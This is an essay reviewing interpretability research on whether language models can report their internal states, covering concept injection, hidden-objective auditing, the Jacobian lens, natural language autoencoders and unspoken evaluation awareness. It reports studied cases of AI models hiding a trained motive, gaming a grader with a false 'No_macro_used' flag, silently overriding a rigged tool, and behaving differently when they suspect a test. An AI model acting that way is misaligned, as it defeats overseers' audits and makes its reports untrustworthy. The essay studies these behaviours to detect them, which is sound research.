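*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests whether detection depends only on how far an injected vector points toward "yes". If it did, reversing a vector that triggers detection would have the opposite effect. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injected the difference between their vectors, in both directions. In 23.3 percent of pairs, both directions triggered detection. The researchers traced this to features that respond to many kinds of injection and suppress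 other features, which otherwise produce the answer "no".

A sceptic could accept most of this account, since it too describes a disturbance that weakens a default "no". The dispute is then about whether the effect is specific to questions about the model's own state. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injections raised the probability of a yes by up to 39.1 percentage points on such questions and by less than 0.2 points on factual ones. But they also shifted the answers to confusing questions, sometimes by more than the answers about the model's state. Confusing questions are the better control because a model has no firm answer to them that could mask a shift. Lederman and Mahowald similarly found little change on ordinary factual questions but many more yes answers to absurd questions that were closer in topic.

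A model detected injections much more often after reading an explanation of how introspection might work. But *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* reports that incorrect explanations and poetic ones about echoes and resonance had similar effects, so the model was probably not using the explanation to examine itself.

There is less evidence that models know what the injected thought is about. *Introspection or entropy?* asked 14 models whether they detected a thought about one concept, such as oceans, after injecting either that concept or a very different one. None said yes significantly more often when the injected concept matched the one in the question. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect an injection without access to its content. When a model does name the right concept, the vector may simply have made the word more likely.

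*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input. The paper suggests that models detect anomalies in general. If so, a model's report would still depend on an internal state, but it would be much less useful than a report of what that state represents.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models, and that companies now need to show that their own models are different, since outsiders cannot run these tests on them. Agreeing on what "introspection" means is unlikely to settle whether models have it. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026)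 notes that some scholars regard even human introspection as an elaborate illusion.

Detecting a thought about dust is also different from explaining a decision. Lindsey came closer to testing such an explanation by inserting an out-of-place word, "bread", as if Claude had written it. When asked about it, Claude called the word an accident. But when Lindsey injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word, Claude accepted it as intended. Its answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state and not only on the text. The second answer was also false, because Claude had not chosen the word in either case.

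### Models trained to hide something

Nothing in these designs encourages the model to conceal what it knows. By contrast, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a motive and keep it secret. They first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws and to deny this motive when asked. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about. This is strong evidence that a planted belief can drive action, since no training example had rewarded those behaviors.

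Four teams who did not know about the motive then examined the model, and three discovered it. The fourth team did not discover it, and could only converse with the model, without access to its weights or training data. One failure is little evidence about conversation as a method. The successful teams could also search training data that contained documents about the flaws. A real auditor might not have this advantage, because the training data might contain no such documents if the motive arose by accident.

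More recent tools may depend less on training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave AI auditors a tool that translates activations into text. These auditors did better than others at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to its training data.

Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues used smaller secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also from 2025. One of their models answered as if it knew that the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked. Writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue was among the most effective ways to recover such secrets. The models evidently still had the information, and training had changed only when they would state it, as with the hiring model that writes what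 it does not believe.

Auditors could also plant beliefs to make a test more realistic, for example by convincing a model that nobody is testing it. Sutradhar and Roger's first attempts to use their method in audits gave negative results, because their small model often already acted as if it believed what an ordinary prompt told it.

### Planted and natural states

A test that works on planted states may not work on states that arise in ordinary training. Lindsey acknowledges this for concept injection, which puts a model in a situation it never encounters in training or use. The other designs at least plant the state through training, but they can change the model in ways that ordinary training does not.

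When Slocum and colleagues examined what their stricter probe responded to, they found features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. A model may therefore store some planted facts partly as things that would be true in an imagined world. They also planted true facts by the same method, which was a good control because the probe then couldn't succeed just by recognizing synthetic text.

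Planting a belief can also damage a model's other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real. A model's score was the average probability it gave to "real" for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones, so 1 means it separated them perfectly and 0 means it could not separate them. The model trained on thousands of facts kept most of the original's ability to tell real things from places such as Hogwarts, but models trained on a single false fact lost it. A model that defends the planted 450°F figure may therefore have become less able to tell fact from fiction in general, which would make its belief in that figure look deeper than it is.

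These problems are probably smallest for plausible facts, the same ones the stricter probe missed, and may be larger for motives. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and caution that many safety applications would need connected systems of beliefs, or values. A planted motive also has a short, definite description for an auditor to find, while one that arises in ordinary training may be a loose collection of habits that can't be described in a single sentence.

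The clear description and telltale documents make a planted motive easier to find, but explicit training to deny it makes it harder, so it is hard to predict whether auditors would find natural motives more or less often. The most direct evidence in these studies that results carry over is that practice at reporting random weights improved models' reports of preferences that nobody had planted. However, this evidence is limited to simple choices between two options, in models with no reason to hide how they choose.

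## Whether speech and silent reasoning share the same states

A model can describe its own reasoning faithfully only if the states it draws on when it speaks are connected to the ones it reasons with. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for this connection in Claude. They found the directions in Claude's activations that make it likely to say a given word, then changed the activations along those directions while Claude worked on problems in which the word never appears.

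The term "global workspace" in the title comes from a prominent neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized systems at once. The team takes no position on whether Claude has experiences, and the tests make sense without the theory.

### The Jacobian lens

A model normally multiplies its activations by a fixed matrix, *W*, only after its last layer, to score possible next tokens. An older method, the logit lens, applies *W* at an earlier layer to see which token the model would choose if it stopped there. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model needs later may never rank highly. The logit lens also assumes that a direction in the activations means the same thing in every layer, which is roughly true of late layers but not of early ones.

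The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures what a small change at one layer does to later outputs. Suppose we slightly nudge the activation *h*(ℓ, *t*) at layer ℓ and token position *t*. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations at that position and at later ones. If the nudge is small enough, the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix called the Jacobian contains the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions *t*, over every position *t*′ from *t* onward, and over 1,000 prompts:

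*J*(ℓ) = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)]

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then treat the result like a final activation:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*(ℓ) *h*))

Here norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output ranks every token in the model's vocabulary. If *J*(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens.

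They average over prompts because a direction can make a word more likely in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. In an invented example, one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in each of ten prompts. Another raises it by 0.9 in a riddle about spiders and has no effect in the other nine. Someone who looked only at the riddle would pick the second direction, but its average effect is 0.09, compared with 0.3 for the first.

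Including later positions also helps. In an invited public review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to this choice. For example, a model that reads "Michael Jordan" immediately retrieves information about basketball, even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

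Each token has its own J-lens vector, the direction that raises that token's score on average. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so a sum of enough of them can probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations one can build by adding non-negative amounts of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually at most 25. Each activation then splits into a J-space part, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder. The J-space part explains at most about 10 percent of the variation in activations, and it has meaningful content only from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers.

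The lens can name a concept only if the model's vocabulary has a single token for it, so the concepts it can name vary between models. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. Qwen, a Chinese model, has single tokens for phrases that mean "what does this mean". Nanda and two colleagues found these tokens in the readout after ambiguous text, such as a line that might or might not begin a poem. Steering against the tokens made Qwen miss puns and rhymes more often, but removing them had little effect.

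### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether a model uses a concept, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another. Let *v*ₛ and *v*ₐ be the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", and let *c*ₛ and *c*ₐ be the amounts of each in the activation *h*. The swap is

*h* → *h* + (*c*ₐ − *c*ₛ)(*v*ₛ − *v*ₐ).

If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" before the swap, it contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" afterward, and everything unrelated to the two vectors stays the same.

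In the simplest test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently picks a sport and then names it. The lens shows "Soccer" just before the answer, and swapping the "Soccer" vector for the "Rugby" vector makes Claude answer "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that what the lens shows therefore affects Claude's processing and isn't just a record of it. But the "Rugby" vector is by definition one that tends to make Claude say "Rugby", so this test reveals little about reasoning.

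A better test is to swap a word that is not itself the answer and see whether the answer changes. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", Claude's most probable answer became "6". They repeated this on 50 prompts that each need one unstated step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement was the most probable in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

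Swapping the unstated animal, "spider", for another took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, "8", for "6". This suggests that the animal swap didn't act on the answer directly, as it would if the vector for "spider" already contained a little of "8". In that case, both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

In another example, Claude had to choose A or B after reading that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these plans between the two prompts, both choices flipped. This result is even harder to explain by overlap between words, because neither "repeat" nor "switch" has any particular connection to the letter B.

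These swaps show that J-lens vectors can redirect reasoning, but directions outside the J-space might do so equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens. Each vector was the average activation on prompts involving the concept, minus the average for other concepts. The prompts asked about the concept in the report test and only implied it in the reasoning test. The researchers then split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

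| What they swapped | New concept among the top five reports | New answer ranked first in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part carried only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in the vectors for the report test and 10 to 15 percent in those for the reasoning test. In the last row, the researchers held the concept's J-space content as it was in the unedited run, so that later layers could not copy the change into the J-space. This removed most of the remainder's effect on reasoning, so that effect apparently works through the J-space. But the control also preserves the original concept, which competes with the new one, so the 6 percent in that row may understate what the remainder could do alone.

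### One state or several

These results place reporting and silent reasoning in the same small part of the activations, but they do not show that both use the same state within it.

The researchers also applied the same swap, such as replacing France with China, to prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and Claude's answers changed to match China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 swaps. Doubling the swap strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for number words.

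Anthropic argues that if Claude had a separate representation of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one of them. That does not follow, because a J-lens vector is an average over many contexts and could change several of them at once, as a steering vector can in the basic test.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish a set of reportable representations from a unified stream. In a set without a stream, some representations might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little influence on each other, and all of them could appear in the lens simply because each can also lead to a word. Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence for a set strong and the evidence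 for a stream suggestive but inconclusive.

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the workspace theory, describe an experiment in the same collection that separates two states. Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and was told to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from late layers of the J-space made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Removing it from early layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but Claude failed to avoid the word about five times as often. Claude therefore needs one state to say "France" and a different one to avoid saying it, even though the lens gives both the same label.

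### Skills that bypass the J-space

Some tasks barely depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the tokens of the question that followed. When they asked for the language, Claude answered "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

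This result matches the pattern in the basic test where only the report changes. But the same swap also changed some of Claude's reasoning, so the division is not simply between talking and acting. *J-Space*, an independent explainer, describes two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and the other for reports and flexible reasoning. However, the swap did not change the passage, so Claude could have identified the language again from the passage's words when it continued the text.

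A test with line lengths does not have this weakness. To continue text with a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters fit on a line. Claude broke its lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". Swapping all counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed its answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed "F" to "S". The same swap did not affect where Claude broke its lines, as expected, since the J-space contained no count to swap. Claude's ability to break lines correctly without a count there is stronger evidence.

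The researchers also removed much of the J-space at once by ablating the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers, except those for words Claude was already likely to say next. On the questions with an unstated step, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from near-perfect to almost zero under the strongest ablation. It kept its scores on multiple-choice exams, on judging whether a text is positive or negative, and on finding answers in a passage. On summaries, translation, analogies and sonnets, it fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact.

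Claude's performance on grade-school math problems held up much better when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Writing a result down seems to replace holding it in the J-space.

The boundary between the two groups of tasks is not obvious. Claude also did much worse on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, even though Anthropic says the J-space is not involved in recalling simple facts. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that do not need it. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, and researchers would still have to test each task to find out whether it is automatic.

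### Practicing reflection

If a model uses the same states to reason and to speak, changing what it would say about a situation should also change what it does there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training Haiku 4.5 to reflect aloud. They started 10,000 tasks, stopped each at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They showed the original Haiku 20 principles from the constitution, Anthropic's written guidelines for Claude, and had it write the answers. They then removed the principles and trained Haiku only on the answers, not on the preceding work.

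In the next two tests, nobody asked the model to reflect. The first used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself, and the model had to write a progress report. The second used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as one with a medical consultant who is supposed to push traditional remedies. A grader scored answers from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for open deception. The researchers ablated J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that training had strengthened, 176 of them in the first test and 63 in the second.

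| Average dishonesty | Original Haiku | After reflection training |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Planted bug, words ablated | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Deceptive role, words ablated | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Training therefore changed behavior it had never directly rewarded or demonstrated. In the planted-bug test, ablating the vectors shrank the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so most of the improvement depended on those vectors. In the role-plays, the ablation made the original model more deceptive too, and the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of that improvement must come from something else, perhaps words that were not on the list.

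Nanda likes the technique but considers it little evidence for the paper's main claim, because several other theories about how models work could have motivated it. For example, training on thousands of thoughtful reflections about honesty might make a model more honest whether or not its speech and silent reasoning share the same states. Slocum and colleagues showed that models can act on what they learn from training documents, and the reflections are also a kind of document.

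The ablation is also open to Nanda's worry that some interventions only change how likely a model is to write certain words, and that those words then change what it does next. The review raises this about a different experiment, in which removing words such as "fake" and "fictional" made Claude less likely to recognize a test and slightly more willing to blackmail. Similarly, a model that is less likely to write "honestly" or "truth" may find it harder to compose a confession, even if it reasons about the situation just as before. The experiments with spiders and with A and B are less vulnerable, because the model answers immediately and the answer is not the swapped word.

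### The replication on Qwen

Nanda finds the evidence that Claude stores intermediate steps in something like a working memory overwhelming, but doubts some of the more detailed claims about its properties. For the review, Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000. The original paper's checks suggest that 25 is enough.

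They report that the core claims replicated, though the results were uneven. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what Qwen reported. Experiments with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the experimenters made a mistake or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The most important difference is in questions with an unstated step. Swapping that step changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda suggests that the questions were too easy. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital and reach "Paris" in one step, rather than first working out "France" and then looking up its capital. Swapping France for China would then change the answer without any chain of reasoning. The timing of the swaps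 in Claude counts against this explanation for Claude, but it remains possible for Qwen.

Harder questions might settle the matter. Until then, the best evidence that silent reasoning passes through reportable states comes from Claude models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. It is also unclear how small a model can be and still show the effect. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failure to replicate it on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether small models have a comparable J-space.

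### Reports about automatic processing

Asking a model a question can add information to the J-space. When Claude had to predict the next word of a sentence that called for an adjective, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked which part of speech came next. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the information was in reportable form when the model acted. The model that walked into a wall may have been able to use the wall's position when answering questions but not when choosing its moves.

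Models may also be better at reporting intermediate results than how they got them. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. If the J-space works as described, Opus could probably report these numbers, but the way it adds 4 and 17 may never enter the J-space. This would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had apparently added 36 and 59 by another method. In the commentary, Dehaene and Naccache draw the same connection and compare Claude's explanation to those people invent for their own actions, but they add that the evidence for this connection in models is still incomplete.

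Gurnee and colleagues caution that a harmful behavior could bypass the J-space too, if training reinforced it often enough. They therefore recommend the J-lens as one tool among several and do not claim it would reveal every plan.

A tester could take the model that rejects a woman and writes "too little experience", and swap "woman" for "man" in its J-space while leaving the application unchanged. If the recommendation changes, the model probably represented her gender in a form it could put into words, so a better question might elicit it. Even then, the model might be able to say that she is a woman but not that her gender affected its decision. If the recommendation changes only when the tester edits the application itself, the bias may operate outside the J-space, and asking the model about it is less likely to help. But the swap could also fail because no single word captures how the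 model represents her gender.

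## Translating activations into text

The Jacobian lens lists words that a model is inclined to say, but doesn't show how they fit together. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate an activation into several sentences. A tester can change a word in the translation, convert the edited text back into an activation, and see whether the model behaves differently.

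### Training by reconstruction

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this explanation and tries to produce the original activation. If *h* is the activation, *z* the explanation and AR(*z*) the reconstructor's output, training minimizes

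L = E[‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²],

the squared distance between the two vectors, averaged over many activations. The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖*h* − *h̄*‖²],

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the loss is 0.15, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

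This loss doesn't require the explanation to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the score rose. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. Training on these summaries alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations that the reconstructor can turn back into the right activation.

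The summaries bring back some of the labeling problem in eliciting latent knowledge, which this method otherwise seems to avoid because nobody has to judge whether an explanation is true. Opus saw only the text, so it guessed what a model would be thinking, much as the human simulator answers with what a person would conclude. Later training corrects such a guess only if the correction improves reconstruction.

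### Asking questions instead

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on about a million examples. Some questions were about a conversation's hidden instructions, such as what tone the assistant was told to use, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. The researchers knew the answers because they had the text that produced the activations. A third task, predicting the words just before or after the activations, requires no labels.

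They then tested the oracles on models retrained to withhold information. One type of model hints at a secret word but never says it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Another type follows coded instructions without revealing them. The oracle was right about these 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method. The oracles were not trained on activations from such retrained models.

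A tester has to know what to ask an oracle. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, nobody had a particular reason to ask whether it took the user for a Russian speaker, but the NLA explanations kept mentioning Russian, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". These results led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response in the original language.

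A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their own oracles and found that simply rewording the questions shifted the oracles' scores by about 10 percent. When they asked one oracle why Claude had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA's mention of something nobody asked about is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a leading question.

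### Invented details

NLA explanations also contain false claims. One explanation of an activation from a short poem quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many of the explanations' claims against the source text. Claims about the text's general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were correct more often than those that appeared once. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

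In Anthropic's NLAs, the rate of false claims in explanations stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that invented content increased as reconstruction improved. It proposes a modified method that limits this increase.

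Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a text is sufficient to identify an activation. For example, a verbalizer might write "this quotes a Korean king" for every passage about Korean court records, even those that don't quote one. The reconstructor would learn which activations go with that sentence and rebuild them accurately, so the loss would not penalize the false claim.

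*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on an independently developed system whose explanations identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained a hidden code. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstruction scores fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the wording does not carry secret information. But a false claim such as "this quotes a Korean king" remains false after translation, and the reconstructor can still use it. A reconstructor that had not trained alongside the verbalizer might be less likely to share conventions for using such claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores explanations with both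 an independent reconstructor and the original one.

Readers can easily check an explanation's claims about the prompt against the prompt's text, but they have no text to compare with a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

### Whose knowledge is it?

A translation can also be true without revealing anything about the model under study. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two older methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* One of them, like oracles, trains a model to answer questions about activations. The trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, given activations, averaged 64 percent on questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The ordinary version also averaged 64 percent, reading only the prompt and the question. Ministral 8B averaged 61 percent with activations and 68 percent without.

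Li and colleagues showed that the activations might not have contributed any information beyond the prompt. They trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. In most categories, this worked about as well as the trained method. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the same problem in evaluating oracles, because an oracle can recover the surrounding text and answer from that.

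Li and colleagues also tested cases in which the translating model knew facts that the model under study did not, and found that the translating model often answered from its own knowledge. For example, if a prompt mentions a person whom only the translating model knows, a correct answer about where that person comes from reveals nothing about the model under study.

These experiments did not include NLAs, but NLAs have a similar problem. An NLA cannot copy the whole prompt when the prompt is longer than the explanation, though it sometimes quotes parts of it. Because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, the two contain much the same information, so it is hard to tell which one supplied the information in an explanation.

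The problem came up when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried NLAs on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that AI auditors with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without access to the training data that had instilled it. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3 percent. The explanations sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study from which the model had learned about the flaws. The NLA's own training text did not include that study, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the model and inherited the model's knowledge of the study.

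The claim that the model was thinking of the study when it wrote a recipe depends on whether the study's name came from the activation or from the verbalizer's memory. An auditor who only wants to find the motive doesn't need to know which. NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, although they presumably inherited the same knowledge. This suggests that the activation at least affected what the verbalizer recalled.

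### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

While testing Claude Mythos Preview before its release, Anthropic examined a training task in which Claude had to write a script without macros, which are shortcuts for generating code. Claude used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader, though Claude had written nothing about a grader. Even if that description is accurate, it doesn't show that the thought affected the script.

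Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar belief in Opus 4.6 by intervening. A user asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in the developer's instructions gave a reward for even numbers. Adding that line changed Opus's choice from always odd to almost always even, such as 42, and Opus never mentioned the reward.

The researchers took explanations of the activation at the end of that line and changed phrases such as "even is rewarded" to "even is penalized". They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and used the difference to steer Opus:

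Δ = AR(*z* edited) − AR(*z*)

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

They averaged this vector over five explanations and added it only at that token. Opus became much more likely to obey the user and give an odd number. A random vector had less effect, and all of Opus's answers were still numbers.

An earlier test with a poem was less convincing. Opus had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanations suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation and steered Opus with the difference between the original and edited versions, it stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering vector may just have made that word more likely. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus's rhyme, though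 it did change the rhyme in the older Haiku 3.5 at another layer.

Neither "reward" nor "penalty" names a number, so the odd-number experiment is better evidence that Opus's belief about the reward influenced its choice. But the vector may instead have made Opus more cautious and therefore more obedient. A tester could distinguish these explanations by using a prompt that rewards odd numbers and having the user ask for an odd number too. Using the vector to change the reward to a penalty should then push Opus toward even numbers if the vector alters its belief, but not if it only makes Opus more obedient.

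The result is also fragile. How often Opus chose even numbers depended on the size of the reward and small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce the behavior through Anthropic's public API. The experiment tests only the claim they edited, so the rest of the explanation could still be invented.

### The rigged tool

In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had given a different result.

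According to the NLA explanations, Opus had already worked out 491 while reading the problem and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which independently support the account of where 491 came from. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus read the problem. When Opus wrote its answer, it drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

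The graphs provide less support for any conclusion about Opus's honesty. The explanations mentioned deception and an incorrect result only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the researchers think Opus noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes Jacobian lens readings from a similar case, in which Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value. Those readings included "hiding" before the tool responded and "secret" right after the wrong result.

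These words don't necessarily indicate a plan to deceive either. The instructions described the tool's output as private, which could explain why "hiding" appeared so early. But the two methods give timings that differ too much to establish what Opus intended.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness

Developers test models to learn how they will behave in ordinary use, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and some models mention it in their reasoning. In one run of the blackmail scenario, where an AI agent faces shutdown, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail and never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

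To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus's transcripts and translated the activations at those tokens into text explanations. Another model judged whether each explanation referred to a test, and its judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 explanations. The researchers counted Opus as aware of a test in a transcript if at least one of the 50 explanations referred to one.

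| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Coding sessions within Anthropic | 4% |
| Conversations with users on claude.ai | under 1% |

Opus never voiced suspicion in the test for destructive actions. The 4 percent comes from two of 50 coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5 percent on ten of 16 evaluations, and Opus never mentioned a test on seven of those ten.

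The percentages are useful for comparison, but they do not measure how strongly Opus believes it is in a test. One positive explanation out of 50 is enough to count a response as showing awareness, so even a small error rate can inflate the percentages. If the judgments were independent, a share of 16 percent would require only about one positive explanation in 290. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than Opus openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

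Nobody can check these results against Opus's actual beliefs, so the researchers changed the situation in three ways that should make Opus more or less suspicious and checked whether the NLA results changed accordingly.

| Change | Result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations compared with ordinary use | More awareness on most evaluations | The verbalizer recognizes the test from traces of the text |
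| Steering toward or away from "this is a test" | Awareness rose or fell on all six evaluations | The verbalizer describes the added vector |
| More realistic prompts | Equal or lower awareness on all 11 evaluations | The verbalizer finds fewer traces of a test in the text |

For the last of these changes, the researchers had Claude rewrite questions to sound like requests from real users. A chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Several of the resulting differences were small enough to be due to chance.

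Li and colleagues' results suggest the alternative explanations in the table. Some of the NLA's explanations named SWE-bench, but a verbalizer that knows the benchmark could make that connection itself from an activation that represents only the code. Steering helps to rule this out because it leaves the prompt unchanged. However, the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, which weakens this evidence. Together, the three results make it likely that Opus often represents that it is being tested without saying so, but they don't establish how often.

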